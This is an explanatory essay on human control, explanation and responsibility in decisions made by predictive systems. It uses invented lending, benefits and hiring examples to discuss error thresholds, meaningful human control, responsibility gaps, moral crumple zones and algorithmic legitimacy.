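# Human control over decisions made by predictive systems, and what explanation and causal understanding add to it

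## How predictive systems reach decisions about people

A *predictive system* is software that learns patterns from past cases and uses them to score or classify new ones. Banks use such systems to judge whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals to identify patients whose condition may worsen, employers to sort job applications, welfare offices to choose which claims to investigate, and courts and parole boards to estimate whether someone will reoffend. The *decision-subject* is the person the decision is about. Sometimes a member of staff, the *reviewer*, sees the system's output before or after the decision and may change the result. How far any of these people can steer, question or answer for a decision depends on how it is made, and many of the choices that matter are made long before a case arises.

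### From past cases to a decision

A predictive system is built from records of past cases. A lender's records describe earlier borrowers, including what the lender knew when it made each loan (income, savings, late payments) and what happened afterwards. The known facts are the *features*. The recorded outcome that the system has to predict is the *target variable*, which for a lender is usually default, meaning that the borrower stopped paying. Choosing the target is itself an ethical decision that somebody has to make.

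*Training* is the search for a formula that connects features to target. In the least-squares method, a standard example, the computer takes the gap between the formula's output and the real outcome for every past case, squares the gaps, adds them up and picks the weights that make the sum as small as possible. The textbook chapter *Classification* describes the ideal result as the function

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

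where X stands for the features, x for one person's values, and Y equals 1 if the outcome occurs. In words, r(x) is the share of people with exactly these features who default. One could picture it as a huge lookup table with a row for every combination of features. No lender has enough past borrowers to fill in all the rows, so training yields an approximation, which rests on some assumption about shape, for instance that each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

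The *score* is the number the system produces for one person. It can be a probability, or points on a scale where more is better. A *threshold* is the cut-off at which the score triggers a decision.

An invented lender will serve as the example. It uses the formula

score = 300 + 4 × income + 10 × savings − 40 × late payments in the past year

with income and savings in thousands of euros, and it approves anyone who reaches 500. Ana has an income of 40, savings of 3 and one late payment. Her score is 300 + 160 + 30 − 40 = 450, and the lender refuses her. The weights in the formula came from training on old loans. The 500 did not: a manager chose it.

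Using the formula to make predictions depends on two assumptions. The first is that new applicants come from the same population as the borrowers in the file, since the pattern may not hold for a different one. The second is that nothing the lender does with a prediction affects the outcome. *Classification* calls this second assumption a major one and notes that practice often violates it, as when a school predicts that a student will drop out and then steps in to help.

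### Two kinds of error

A *false positive* occurs when the system flags a person for an outcome that would not have happened. Here, the lender refuses an applicant who would have repaid. A *false negative* is the opposite mistake, where the lender approves an applicant who then defaults. The false positive rate is the share of all good payers whom the lender refuses, and the false negative rate is the share of all defaulters whom it approves.

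Suppose the lender tests its formula on 1,000 old loans that it granted before it had any score. It knows that 900 of these borrowers repaid and 100 defaulted. The table gives invented results for two thresholds. The costs count €500 of lost profit for each good payer refused.

| Approval threshold | Good payers refused | Defaulters approved | Total cost if each default loses 5,000 | Total cost if each default loses 2,000 |
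|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 270 of 900 (30%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 260,000 | 185,000 |
| 450 | 135 of 900 (15%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 317,500 | 167,500 |

If the lender lowers the threshold from 500 to 450, it rejects half as many good payers but accepts twice as many defaulters. The better threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If the lender loses 5,000 euros on a default, 500 is better. If it loses 2,000, 450 is better, and Ana gets her loan with the same score as before.

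Let p be an applicant's probability of default, L the loss from a default and G the profit from a good loan. Lending costs p × L on average and refusing costs (1 − p) × G, so the general rule is to refuse whenever p is greater than G / (G + L). When L and G are equal, the cut-off is one half, which is the result that *Classification* gives for a system meant only to make as few errors as possible. With G at 500, the cut-off is about 9% when a default loses 5,000 and 20% when it loses 2,000. Of the 160 old borrowers who scored from 450 up to 500, 25 defaulted, or about 16%, so the lender should refuse people like Ana if a default loses 5,000 and lend to them if it loses 2,000. Both L and G are the lender's money, so the calculation leaves out what Ana loses by being refused unless somebody adds it.

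Accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing a threshold. At a threshold of 500, the formula classifies 705 of the 1,000 borrowers correctly. A lender that approved everyone would be correct for 900 of them, but at 5,000 euros per default it would lose 500,000 euros instead of 260,000. A refusal also doesn't mean that default was likely, since 270 of the 345 people refused at the threshold of 500 would have paid.

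Statisticians often draw the trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of defaulters caught against the share of good payers refused at every possible threshold. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a riskier score than a randomly chosen good payer. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A manager who changes the threshold moves to another point on the same curve, so improving the curve itself takes more informative features or a better model.

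Once the lender uses the formula to decide who gets a loan, it also can no longer identify false positives, because the applicants it refuses have no repayment record. Every false negative still shows up in the accounts as a bad loan.

### Statistical prediction since the 1920s

Tables of past cases are much older than computers. Edmond Halley's life table of 1693 tabulated births and deaths in one town, and estimates of this kind helped to price annuities. Prediction about individual offenders came with parole. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003) recounts how American states gave parole boards wide discretion over release. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. He took 21 facts about each man, such as the offence, the sentence, his age and his earlier offences, and gave one point for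 each favourable one. In his table of 1,000 men, later reprinted by Karl Schuessler, 1.5% of those with 16 or more points violated parole, against 76% of those with 2 to 4. Even so, a board that refused parole to everyone below 7 points would have held back 110 men, about 34 of whom kept the terms of their parole. A follow-up model of 1931 included a factor that was not neutral, "social type", with "hobo" among its categories. A recent history, *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2026), places Burgess's work in the context of eugenic criminology.

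Three prison psychiatrists had also judged parole prospects. They predicted success slightly better than Burgess's count and failure much worse, and they left many cases undecided. The psychologist Paul Meehl made such comparisons a research question. His 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, gathered about 20 studies that compared a formula with a professional's informal judgement, and the formula did at least as well in all of them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136 studies. The formula clearly won in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the professional won in 8. A clear win meant a difference roughly as large as that between 50% and 60% correct.

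In most of these studies the professionals had all the information the formula used and more, so the result is hard to attribute to an unfair test. Grove and Meehl excluded comparisons in which the professional could decline to judge a hard case while the formula had to predict every one. That makes the comparison fair, but in practice a loan officer who is unsure about Ana can put off the decision and ask her for another document. The result is also about accuracy, and a more accurate forecast of who will fail does not settle what to do about it or who is responsible for the mistakes.

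Systems of this kind are now routine in some fields. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government brief, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI linked to their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About half of the hospitals surveyed responded, and the definition includes traditional statistical models as well as machine learning. *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), from the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, puts the share of EU banks that deploy AI at 92%, but that includes chatbots and software that writes up meetings. AI for credit scoring is much rarer. The European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) draws on ten banks that described using it. They made up about 67% of the large banks that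 reported having it in production, which implies a total of around fifteen. That count presumably excludes older statistical scorecards.

### Rules, trained models and language models

Burgess's tally was close to a *hand-written rule*, in which people choose the features and decide how much each one counts. Another example is the body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height, with 30 as a possible cut-off for diabetes risk. Anyone can read such a rule and calculate its result on paper. But its numbers may fit the outcome badly. The body mass index, for example, tends to overstate risk for tall people.

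In a *learned model*, the weights come from training. Ana's formula is a very small learned model. Larger models can combine thousands of steps. For example, gradient boosting, which banks use to detect fraud, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. No bank in the ECB workshops let a model keep learning after deployment, so the formula stays the same until staff retrain it.

*Language models*, the systems behind chatbots, learn from a vast body of text to continue or answer a passage. An institution such as a lender can use one as an assessor by giving it an application with written instructions and asking for a rating or a recommendation. Nobody knows what default rate a rating of 7 out of 10 corresponds to unless someone has fitted the ratings to the lender's own loans or compared a batch of ratings with what borrowers did. Staff can read the criteria in the instructions, but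 the model also applies criteria it learned from its training text, and nobody can list those.

None of the banks in the 2025 workshops reported using generative AI, which includes language models, for credit scoring. They cited development time, expense and trustworthiness as reasons. However, the EBA found that 55% of surveyed banks used general-purpose or agentic AI (software that acts with high autonomy) in other processes that affect consumers, such as fraud alerts and help for call-centre staff. The EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026) lists both as possible answers to its question on how banks score credit.

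### What happens to the score

Under *full automation*, the comparison with the threshold is the decision, and the system sends Ana's refusal without anyone having looked at her case. People still shaped the decision earlier, when they chose the features and the threshold.

The score can instead go to a reviewer as a *recommendation*. A loan officer might see that Ana's late payment was the bank's own mistake and approve her anyway. But an officer with two hundred files to clear by evening may accept the recommendations without checking them, which in practice is little different from full automation.

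An organisation can also pass the scores it calculates to another organisation. For example, a credit agency calculates a score, and a bank, landlord or phone company applies its own cut-off. If the bank refuses someone, the agency can point out that it did not make that decision, and the bank can point out that it did not calculate the score.

Banks mix these arrangements. In the ECB workshops, banks said they generally used AI credit scores to support human decisions, but often automated decisions on small retail loans. The ECB did not assess these accounts. The banks also disagreed about what having a "human in the loop" means, and some took it to mean explaining the decision to a customer who asked. Under that definition, a loan refusal that no person considered still has a human in the loop if someone explains it to the customer on request.

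### Whose control is at stake

The *institution* chooses the target variable, the threshold and the degree of automation, and it can decide not to use a system at all. Often it did not build the system, so the supplier makes some of these choices. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of American hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplies their health records software. The *reviewer* can influence single cases, within the limits of time, information and permission to disagree. The *decision-subject* usually has the least influence. Ana can choose what to do before she applies, and she can complain afterwards.

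What each of them can do depends on what they know, and three kinds of claim are easy to confuse. To *predict* is to estimate an outcome from the available facts, as in the statement that about 16% of past borrowers in Ana's score band defaulted. To *explain* is to give someone reasons they can understand for the system's output, for instance that the late payment lowered Ana's score. To *cause* is to change the outcome, as a smaller loan might if Ana would repay it but default on a larger one.

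*Agency*, in a basic sense, is the capacity to act for one's own reasons. Ana exercises it when she decides to save before applying, and so does an officer who overrules a recommendation because she thinks it is wrong. *Control* is the ability to change a result, including by stopping it, though philosophers have proposed stricter conditions. *Understanding algorithmic decision-making* (Castelluccia and Le Métayer, 2019), a study for the European Parliament, defines *accountability* as an obligation to justify one's actions, with the risk of sanctions if the justification is inadequate.

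A person may have one of the three without the others. A manager may have to account for a model that only the supplier can change, and a reviewer may see that a score is wrong but lack the authority to depart from it. Several bodies can also share accountability. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI named more than one body as accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. These bodies may check the model independently, or each may expect another to catch the fault.

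## What it takes for people to remain in control and responsible

### Presence without control

The loan officer who must clear two hundred files in an eight-hour day has a little over two minutes for each. The bank can truthfully say that a person decides every case, but she may have little control. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), being in control requires goals, a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to handle the variety of situations that come up, and subordinate parts whose own goals fit those of the whole. The officer falls short on most of these. She sees Ana's case only as a score and a few figures, and she has no time to weigh them. If the bank pays her by the file, her goal is no longer careful lending. She may also be unable to intervene. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, mention designs in which a person can dispute the output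 but the software stops the correction from taking effect.

Nobody controls everything all the time, so it helps to ask about control over a particular goal. A bank may control its total losses from default very well but have no control over whether it treats Ana fairly.

*What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) cites a survey of the controllability of AI in which Nguyen and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal from normative control. *Causal control* is the technical ability to intervene in a system. *Normative control* also requires that the intervention be informed and justified, and that the person making it have the authority to do so. A loan officer who clicks "approve" or "refuse" at random has causal control over the loans but lacks normative control, because the decisions are neither informed nor justified.

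*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most developed account of what the stronger kind of control involves. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments agreed that humans should keep such control but could not say exactly what it was. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their account to weapons and self-driving cars and hold that it applies equally to automated decisions that rely on machine learning. They start from the older question of when a person is responsible for her own actions.

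### Guidance control

*Compatibilists* are philosophers who think people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary causes, such as upbringing or brain chemistry. On this view, responsibility depends on how a person arrives at an action, so handing part of the work to a machine does not automatically end that person's responsibility. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an influential version in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They call the control that responsibility requires *guidance control*, which has two conditions.

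The first condition is *reasons-responsiveness*. The process that leads to an action must be able to recognise reasons for and against it, and to act on them, across a sufficiently wide range of circumstances. A person may recognise a reason but be unable to act on it. For example, someone with agoraphobia may see that a person in the street needs help and agree that she ought to go out, but she is excused if she is unable to leave the house.

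The test is how the same process would behave in other circumstances, not whether the person could have brought about another result. Suppose a loan officer refuses a loan on good evidence, unaware that the software would have blocked an approval anyway. She is responsible for her refusal because she would have decided differently on different evidence, even though she could not have changed the outcome.

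The second condition is *ownership*, which means that the process must be the person's own. She must believe, on the basis of evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for those effects. People who act under brainwashing or hidden manipulation do not meet this condition. Someone can meet it even when she knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin, because she chose the random method and is responsible for the result.

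### Tracking and tracing

Fischer and Ravizza wrote about the mind of a single person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat technology as part of the process by which people make decisions, so "the system" means the software together with its users, the organisation and the rules around it. Each of the two conditions then has a counterpart in this wider system.

*Tracking* is the counterpart of reasons-responsiveness. It requires the whole system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. For the factual part, the two philosophers borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if her belief would have changed had the facts been different.

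An invented benefits office shows what this demands. The office pays a housing allowance and uses a predictive system to score claims for the risk of overpayment. The target variable is whether past investigators recorded an overpayment. A high score suspends payment until a caseworker has looked at the claim. If the system tracked the relevant fact, two statements would hold:

- If a claimant were receiving money without a right to it, the system would flag the claim.
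- If the claimant had a right to the money, the system would not flag it.

Lena claims the allowance and works irregular hours in a warehouse. The system flags her because her income changes every month, as did the incomes of many people whom investigators found to have been overpaid. She has reported every payslip correctly, but that makes no difference to her score. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the same fault with an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials calculated welfare debts from averaged annual income, which also disadvantaged people with irregular earnings.

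No statistical system passes this test every time, so people have to decide how reliable tracking must be for a given purpose. Whether a lender may refuse 30% of good payers, as the formula described earlier did, depends largely on how a refusal affects them.

The moral part of tracking concerns what to do about the facts. If a suspension would leave Lena unable to pay her rent, that is a reason to keep paying her during the inquiry, even if the evidence against her is fairly strong. The software has no data on her rent arrears, so it cannot respond to them. A caseworker who sees the arrears and is allowed to continue the payments can respond, and then so does the system as a whole. The office could also change the circumstances in which the software operates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. The office could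 similarly adopt a rule that payments always continue until an investigator has finished. Lena might then have to deal with some correspondence after a false alarm, but she would not lose her home because of it.

*Tracing*, the counterpart of ownership, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for its effects. The name comes from cases such as the drunk driver who can no longer control the car but was in control when he decided to drink, so his responsibility traces back to that decision.

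One person has to meet both requirements, but organisations easily split them between people. For example, the engineers at the office's supplier may know that the score is unreliable for people with irregular earnings, but assume that caseworkers will catch the mistakes. The head of the office may know that she answers for every suspension, but believe that a high score is close to proof. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so nobody is well placed to stop what happens to Lena. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and conclude that such a system is outside meaningful human control even if nobody intends to misuse it.

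Because responsibility can be traced back to earlier decisions, people also have duties before anything goes wrong. Before relying on a collision-avoidance system, a pilot ought to check whether it will let him do what he should do in an emergency, and designers ought to make that check feasible. Before signing the contract, the head of the benefits office could ask how many honest claimants the system flags and whether caseworkers can lift a suspension. Responsibility for later harm traces back to her decision to sign if she didn't ask, or to the supplier if it gave her false answers.

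### Whose reasons the system should track

Under the definition of tracking, the reasons a system responds to may belong to designers, legislators or users, as long as they are human. Suppose a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows cannot follow the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it responds to her reasons and she understands it. By the same reasoning, a minister who wants to save money by frightening people away from benefits, and buys a system that does so, has that system under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider such control necessary for a system to be morally good, but not sufficient.

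Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that tracking should concern a different kind of reason. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A *motivating reason* is the belief and desire that actually lead someone to act. Someone who is mistaken can have a motivating reason without a normative one. For example, a caseworker might suspend a claim because she thinks a second bank account hides income, when the account belongs to the claimant's child.

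His argument relies on the idea of guidance control. A person with an irresistible addiction has motivating reasons to take the drug, since she wants it and believes that it will give her a high. She lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, she would count as in control, and the theory could not explain the cases it was meant for. It follows that a benefits system should respond to the facts that justify a suspension, and that carrying out the minister's wishes is not enough.

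Veluwenkamp then finds a conflict within the framework. Some of its supporters use tracking to identify who is responsible, because they think the people whose reasons a system follows are the people in control of it. But according to many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning that they are the same for everyone. If Lena's suffering is a reason against suspension, it is a reason for the caseworker, the supplier and the minister alike. Tracking then cannot identify which of them is responsible, because the reasons don't belong to any one of them in particular. A defender of the framework could reject those moral theories, which is a large concession, or go back to motivating reasons and lose the support of the theory of guidance control. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracking only to determine whether a system responds to good reasons,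 and tracing to determine who is responsible.

This division suits the benefits office, where the question of whether the system treats Lena properly is separate from the question of who answers for it. But an office can only build in what somebody believes to be a good reason, so someone still needs the authority to decide. A system that tracks only normative reasons can also be overbearing. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. He has no good reason to go, but it is doubtful that the car should refuse. One proposal is to fix in advance which moral considerations a system may take into account. A car might then have to stay off other people's lawns but not be allowed to override its passenger's choice of destination.

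### When reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often fail to single out a best option. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. For many people, neither career is better, but the two are not equally good either. If they were, adding a small bonus to the lawyer's salary would settle the choice, but most people who were undecided would remain so.

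A hiring score cannot represent this relation. Suppose Abigail has long experience, April has rarer skills, and the system gives Abigail 71 points and April 70. It ranks Abigail first even if the reasons for hiring each of them do not determine a ranking. A proposal by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio has the same difficulty. It orders reasons by how closely they bear on a system's behaviour and includes rules for which reason prevails in a conflict. Kozlovski replies that weighing reasons this way requires a common unit, which designers may have to invent.

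The objection is weaker for a pure forecast, because Ana's savings and her late payment can both be measured by their effect on the probability of default. The objection returns when somebody has to weigh the lender's losses against the effect of a refusal on Ana.

Philosophers disagree about what to do in such cases. One approach is to pick one acceptable definition of "best candidate" and apply it to everyone, even though another would have been just as legitimate. Ruth Chang holds that a person can commit herself to one of the options and so give herself a new reason for choosing it. A manager might decide that her team should be one that trains newcomers, and hire April. On Chang's view, people shape their own lives by making such commitments, so a system that simply prints one name takes that opportunity from the manager. But these commitments can also conceal favouritism and prejudice,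 and an employer has good reason to want the same tie-break for every applicant. A third suggestion is that a system should decline to give a recommendation when the reasons do not settle the matter, which would make it much less useful if such cases are common. Kozlovski believes they are, but says researchers still need to show this with real cases.

### Participation on the system's terms

Meaningful control could also fail when the people concerned can speak but nothing they say can affect the decision. Pozzi (2023), in *How much credibility does my testimony deserve?*, describes Kathryn, a woman in acute pain who did not get the medication she needed because an automated system had given her a high risk score for opioid misuse. Kathryn knew she was not addicted and had never misused drugs, but she could not overturn the result by saying so. Physicians also have a personal reason to follow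 the score, because they can face legal action if they prescribe too much.

In Cao's summary, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, argue that formal participation is not enough if a system accepts only preferences that the model can recognise and systematically excludes other experiences and values. The benefits office could have this problem even if nobody there is hostile to claimants. If its form has a field for monthly income but nowhere to report that an employer pays late, Lena cannot communicate what matters, however carefully she fills it in.

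*Epistemic injustice* is a wrong done to someone as a source of knowledge, for instance by giving her word less credit than it deserves. *Privilege Under Review* (2026) disputes some of the claims about it in health care. It argues that there may be no epistemic injustice at all unless there is support for certain assumptions about how people form beliefs in settings that use AI. It also rejects the assumption that such injustice always rules a system out or conflicts with meaningful human control. The demand for evidence is reasonable. Some patients do hide drug use, and a doctor who doubts a patient on strong evidence does her no injustice. In Kathryn's case, however, her true statement could not change the outcome, which is a failure of tracking whether or not one also calls it an injustice.

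### The responsibility gap

If nobody meets the conditions for control, perhaps nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias made this argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It can be set out as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she could know the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A learning system acts on patterns that it has acquired from data or experience, and neither its maker nor its operator can predict how it will behave in new situations.
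3. They therefore lack the knowledge and control that responsibility for this behaviour requires.
4. The machine cannot bear the responsibility itself.
5. So when such behaviour causes harm, nobody is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or live with a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow used a similar argument against autonomous weapons. According to Veluwenkamp, Sparrow found it unsatisfactory to hold the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine responsible, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death.

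The second premise is weaker than it looks for many predictive systems. The lender's formula does not change between retrainings. The lender cannot foresee an unknown applicant's score, but it knows from old loans roughly what share of good payers the formula rejects. People are often responsible for risks they knowingly impose, even if they cannot tell who will be hurt. A company that sells a drug with a known rate of serious side effects is not excused because it could not predict which patients would suffer them.

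Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that responsibility gaps exist. In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), they argue that some harms are nobody's fault, so no blame is missing. For other harms, the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators who allowed an unacceptable risk. They see the real danger as a *control gap*, which exists when a machine is less safe than it morally ought to be. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), objects that the argument for such gaps relies on too narrow an idea of responsibility. Blaming someone is only one of several ways to hold people to account, and he thinks existing practices are flexible enough to deal with new technology.

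These replies answer only part of the worry. Veluwenkamp distinguishes whether someone is responsible from whether anyone can find out who. Even if Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are right, April or Lena may face a supplier, a data provider, an accreditation body and an employer, each of which contributed a little and knows only its own part. To a claimant who cannot find out whom to blame, this may feel much like a gap, but it calls for different remedies, such as better records and clearer contracts.

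### Herbert and the biased recommendation

Kozlovski uses a hiring case to make the disagreement more precise. Herbert is a human resources executive with the final say over hiring. He interviews and ranks the candidates, hires Abigail and rejects April. April complains that he rejected her because of her ethnicity, and a panel finds him responsible. In a second version, from Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), Herbert excludes April because a hiring system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women, but it is accredited, so Herbert has good reason to believe that it has no such bias. He receives no reasons for its recommendation.

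The panel's verdict could mean any of three things. *Accountability* is being a proper target of blame or sanctions. *Answerability* is being the person who can explain and justify the decision. *Attributability* is about whether the decision expresses the person's own values.

| Sense of responsibility | Herbert decides alone | Herbert follows the system |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | He knew what he was doing and controlled it, so blame is appropriate | He could not know that he was discriminating |
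| Answerability | He can give the grounds for rejecting April | He can say why he trusted the system but not why it rejected her |
| Attributability | The rejection reflects his prejudice | The rejection reflects no value of his |

Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is not directly responsible in any of these senses, but someone may still be responsible. Herbert chose to rely on the system, as someone might choose to toss a coin, but he had evidence in its favour, so responsibility traces back to the people who accredited, sold and bought it. If the accreditors never tested the system on Black women, they are the obvious candidates for blame. If they tested it competently and the bias went undetected despite every reasonable check, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call the harm blameless.

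Baum and colleagues argue that explanations would restore Herbert's responsibility. Decision support systems should give reasons for their advice, as human experts do. An explanation should show which information counted for or against a recommendation and how strongly, and be short enough to use. If Herbert had read that April's ethnicity counted against her and had still gone ahead, he would have known what he was doing and would have been to blame.

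In practice, Herbert might not learn this from an explanation, because the bias could work through a feature that looks legitimate, such as a gap in employment. He might read "two years without work", find it a sensible concern and reject April with more confidence than before. Such discrimination shows up when someone compares many applicants, for example by checking whether the system penalises the same gap less in white men, but Herbert sees one file at a time. The company could make that comparison without explaining any recommendation, which supports Santoni de Sio's view, quoted by Kozlovski, that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing responsibility gaps.

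Kozlovski raises two more difficulties. A system may combine thousands of variables, each with a tiny effect, so any short list of reasons is misleading. Also, giving reasons for a choice does not justify it over the alternatives. His example is a meal planner that picks a banana over a pear because the banana is creamy, without explaining why creaminess matters more than the pear's sweetness. Such an explanation may be enough for accountability, since the user mainly needs to know that the recommendation was not based on a bad reason. Answerability requires more. A doctor who gives an organ to one patient has to be able to tell the other why, and listing the first patient's good points does not explain why they outweighed the other's. For attributability, Herbert would also have to know and share the value judgements behind the recommendation.

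Explanations can still help, because they would make a crude bias visible and could let Herbert notice a factual mistake in April's file. But each explanation also gives him more to check and answer for, so the company should give him time and authority along with the information. Whether the company also owes April an explanation is a separate question.

### The moral crumple zone

Organisations can also hold the wrong person responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may take the moral and legal blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

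One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They reacted wrongly, and much of the public discussion blamed them. Elish points out that automation had also left pilots with little practice in this kind of flying.

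Herbert could end up in the same position. His name is on the rejection letter, and dismissing him would be cheaper for the company than withdrawing a system it uses for every vacancy. Cao, citing Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2023), notes that people who use generative AI are often held responsible for its harmful outputs more readily than they get full credit for its good ones. If this also applies to reviewers, a caseworker who overrules a score takes a personal risk and gains little if she is right.

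The moral crumple zone is also a reason to be wary of closing the responsibility gap by naming a responsible officer, which an organisation can always do on paper. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Kozlovski stresses that naming the driver or an engineer as responsible would not satisfy tracing, because that person also needs suitable training and a system that lets them act in time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that legally blaming someone who lacked the corresponding control is unfair and may also fail in court.

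Some operators who are blamed deserve it. A reviewer who has an hour for each file, sees a clear error and lets it pass out of laziness deserves criticism, whatever the supplier did. Whether blame is fair depends on how much information, time and authority the person actually had. Experiments on reviewers help to judge this because they show what people in that position can detect.

### Rule by algorithm

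So far the question has been who answers for a particular decision. When the decision-maker is a public authority, citizens also have a claim to take part in how it governs them. John Danaher, a philosopher of law, argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that rule by algorithm, or "algocracy", weakens this claim. He sets aside worries about privacy and secret data collection and concentrates on opacity, the condition in which those who need to know the grounds for an output cannot know them. In outline:

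1. Public decision procedures are legitimate only if the people subject to them can participate in them and understand their grounds.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces the scope for both.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher models his argument on David Estlund's case against rule by experts. Estlund accepts that some people may know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them the right to rule, because others can reasonably refuse to accept their authority. By the same reasoning, predicting overpayment better than any caseworker does not give a benefits system the right to decide claims.

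A serious objection to the second premise is that citizens never had much of a part in individual decisions. Few of them understand how a tax office selects returns for audit, and a caseworker's intuition is at least as hard to inspect as a formula. Citizens take part earlier, when they elect the legislature that sets the rules. But this objection assumes that the legislature's rules still decide cases, and in Lena's case no parliament voted that irregular earnings should count against her.

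Another objection is that results matter. If a predictive system leads to fewer wrongful suspensions, claimants might reasonably prefer it to a procedure they understand but that treats them worse. Danaher accepts that good outcomes are part of legitimacy, but he doubts they can fully replace participation and sees a loss in giving up either.

Danaher considers two responses. *Resistance* means keeping algorithms out of some public decisions, which gives up whatever they do well. *Accommodation* means helping people keep up with algorithms, for instance through human review or greater transparency. He expects neither to succeed without damaging other things people value in public decision-making. His pessimism about review seems justified if the reviewer has only two minutes per file.

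The framework of meaningful human control offers a partial answer, since the reasons a system tracks can be those of legislators and, through them, of citizens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a self-driving car should obey the traffic rules that society sets through its public authorities, whatever its driver would prefer. A benefits system could follow published choices about what justifies a suspension and how many honest claimants the office may wrongly suspend for each overpayment it finds. Kozlovski's argument suggests that no calculation will produce a single correct ratio, which is a good reason for elected representatives to debate it. If the supplier picks the threshold instead, that debate doesn't happen, and citizens may not know there was a choice.

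## What patterns in data can and cannot tell a decision-maker

### The "end of theory"

A lender or benefits office that is unhappy with its predictions could try to collect more data. In *The End of Theory* (2008), Chris Anderson, the editor in chief of *Wired*, claimed that with enough data nobody needs to know why a pattern exists. Scientists had traditionally started from a hypothesis, because two things can go together by coincidence. Anderson thought computers could now search millions of gigabytes of records without one. "Correlation is enough," he wrote. His main example was Google, which ranked web pages by the links pointing to them, without a theory of why one page was better than another. He extended the claim to human behaviour, which he thought it was enough to track and measure.

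Critics replied within days. *The End of Theory? Not Likely* (2008), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, called the essay a new low point for the magazine. The physicist Sean Carroll, in *What Good is a Theory?* (2008), agreed that giant datasets need new methods, but pointed out that physicists cannot keep all their data. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would store about 15 petabytes a year but create data at 10 petabytes per second, so a year's archive would equal about a second and a half of output. A "trigger" must quickly select which collisions to keep, and nobody can design one without some idea of what is worth looking for. Lenders make similar choices on a smaller scale, as when someone decided that Ana's file should record a late payment but not the reason for it.

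Anderson was right about some tasks, including his example of translation. Language models now translate well although nobody has given them a theory of grammar. But a translator only has to reproduce what people already do with language, and a bilingual reader can check the result. A hospital or a lender uses a pattern to make a decision about someone, and acting on that decision may change the conditions that produced the pattern.

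### What a hypothesis adds

A hypothesis is a claim about how something works that could turn out to be false. Ana's lender has found that people with late payments default more often. One hypothesis is that these customers forget to pay and let the debt grow. Another is that they run out of money before the end of the month. Both hypotheses are consistent with the lender's records of old loans.

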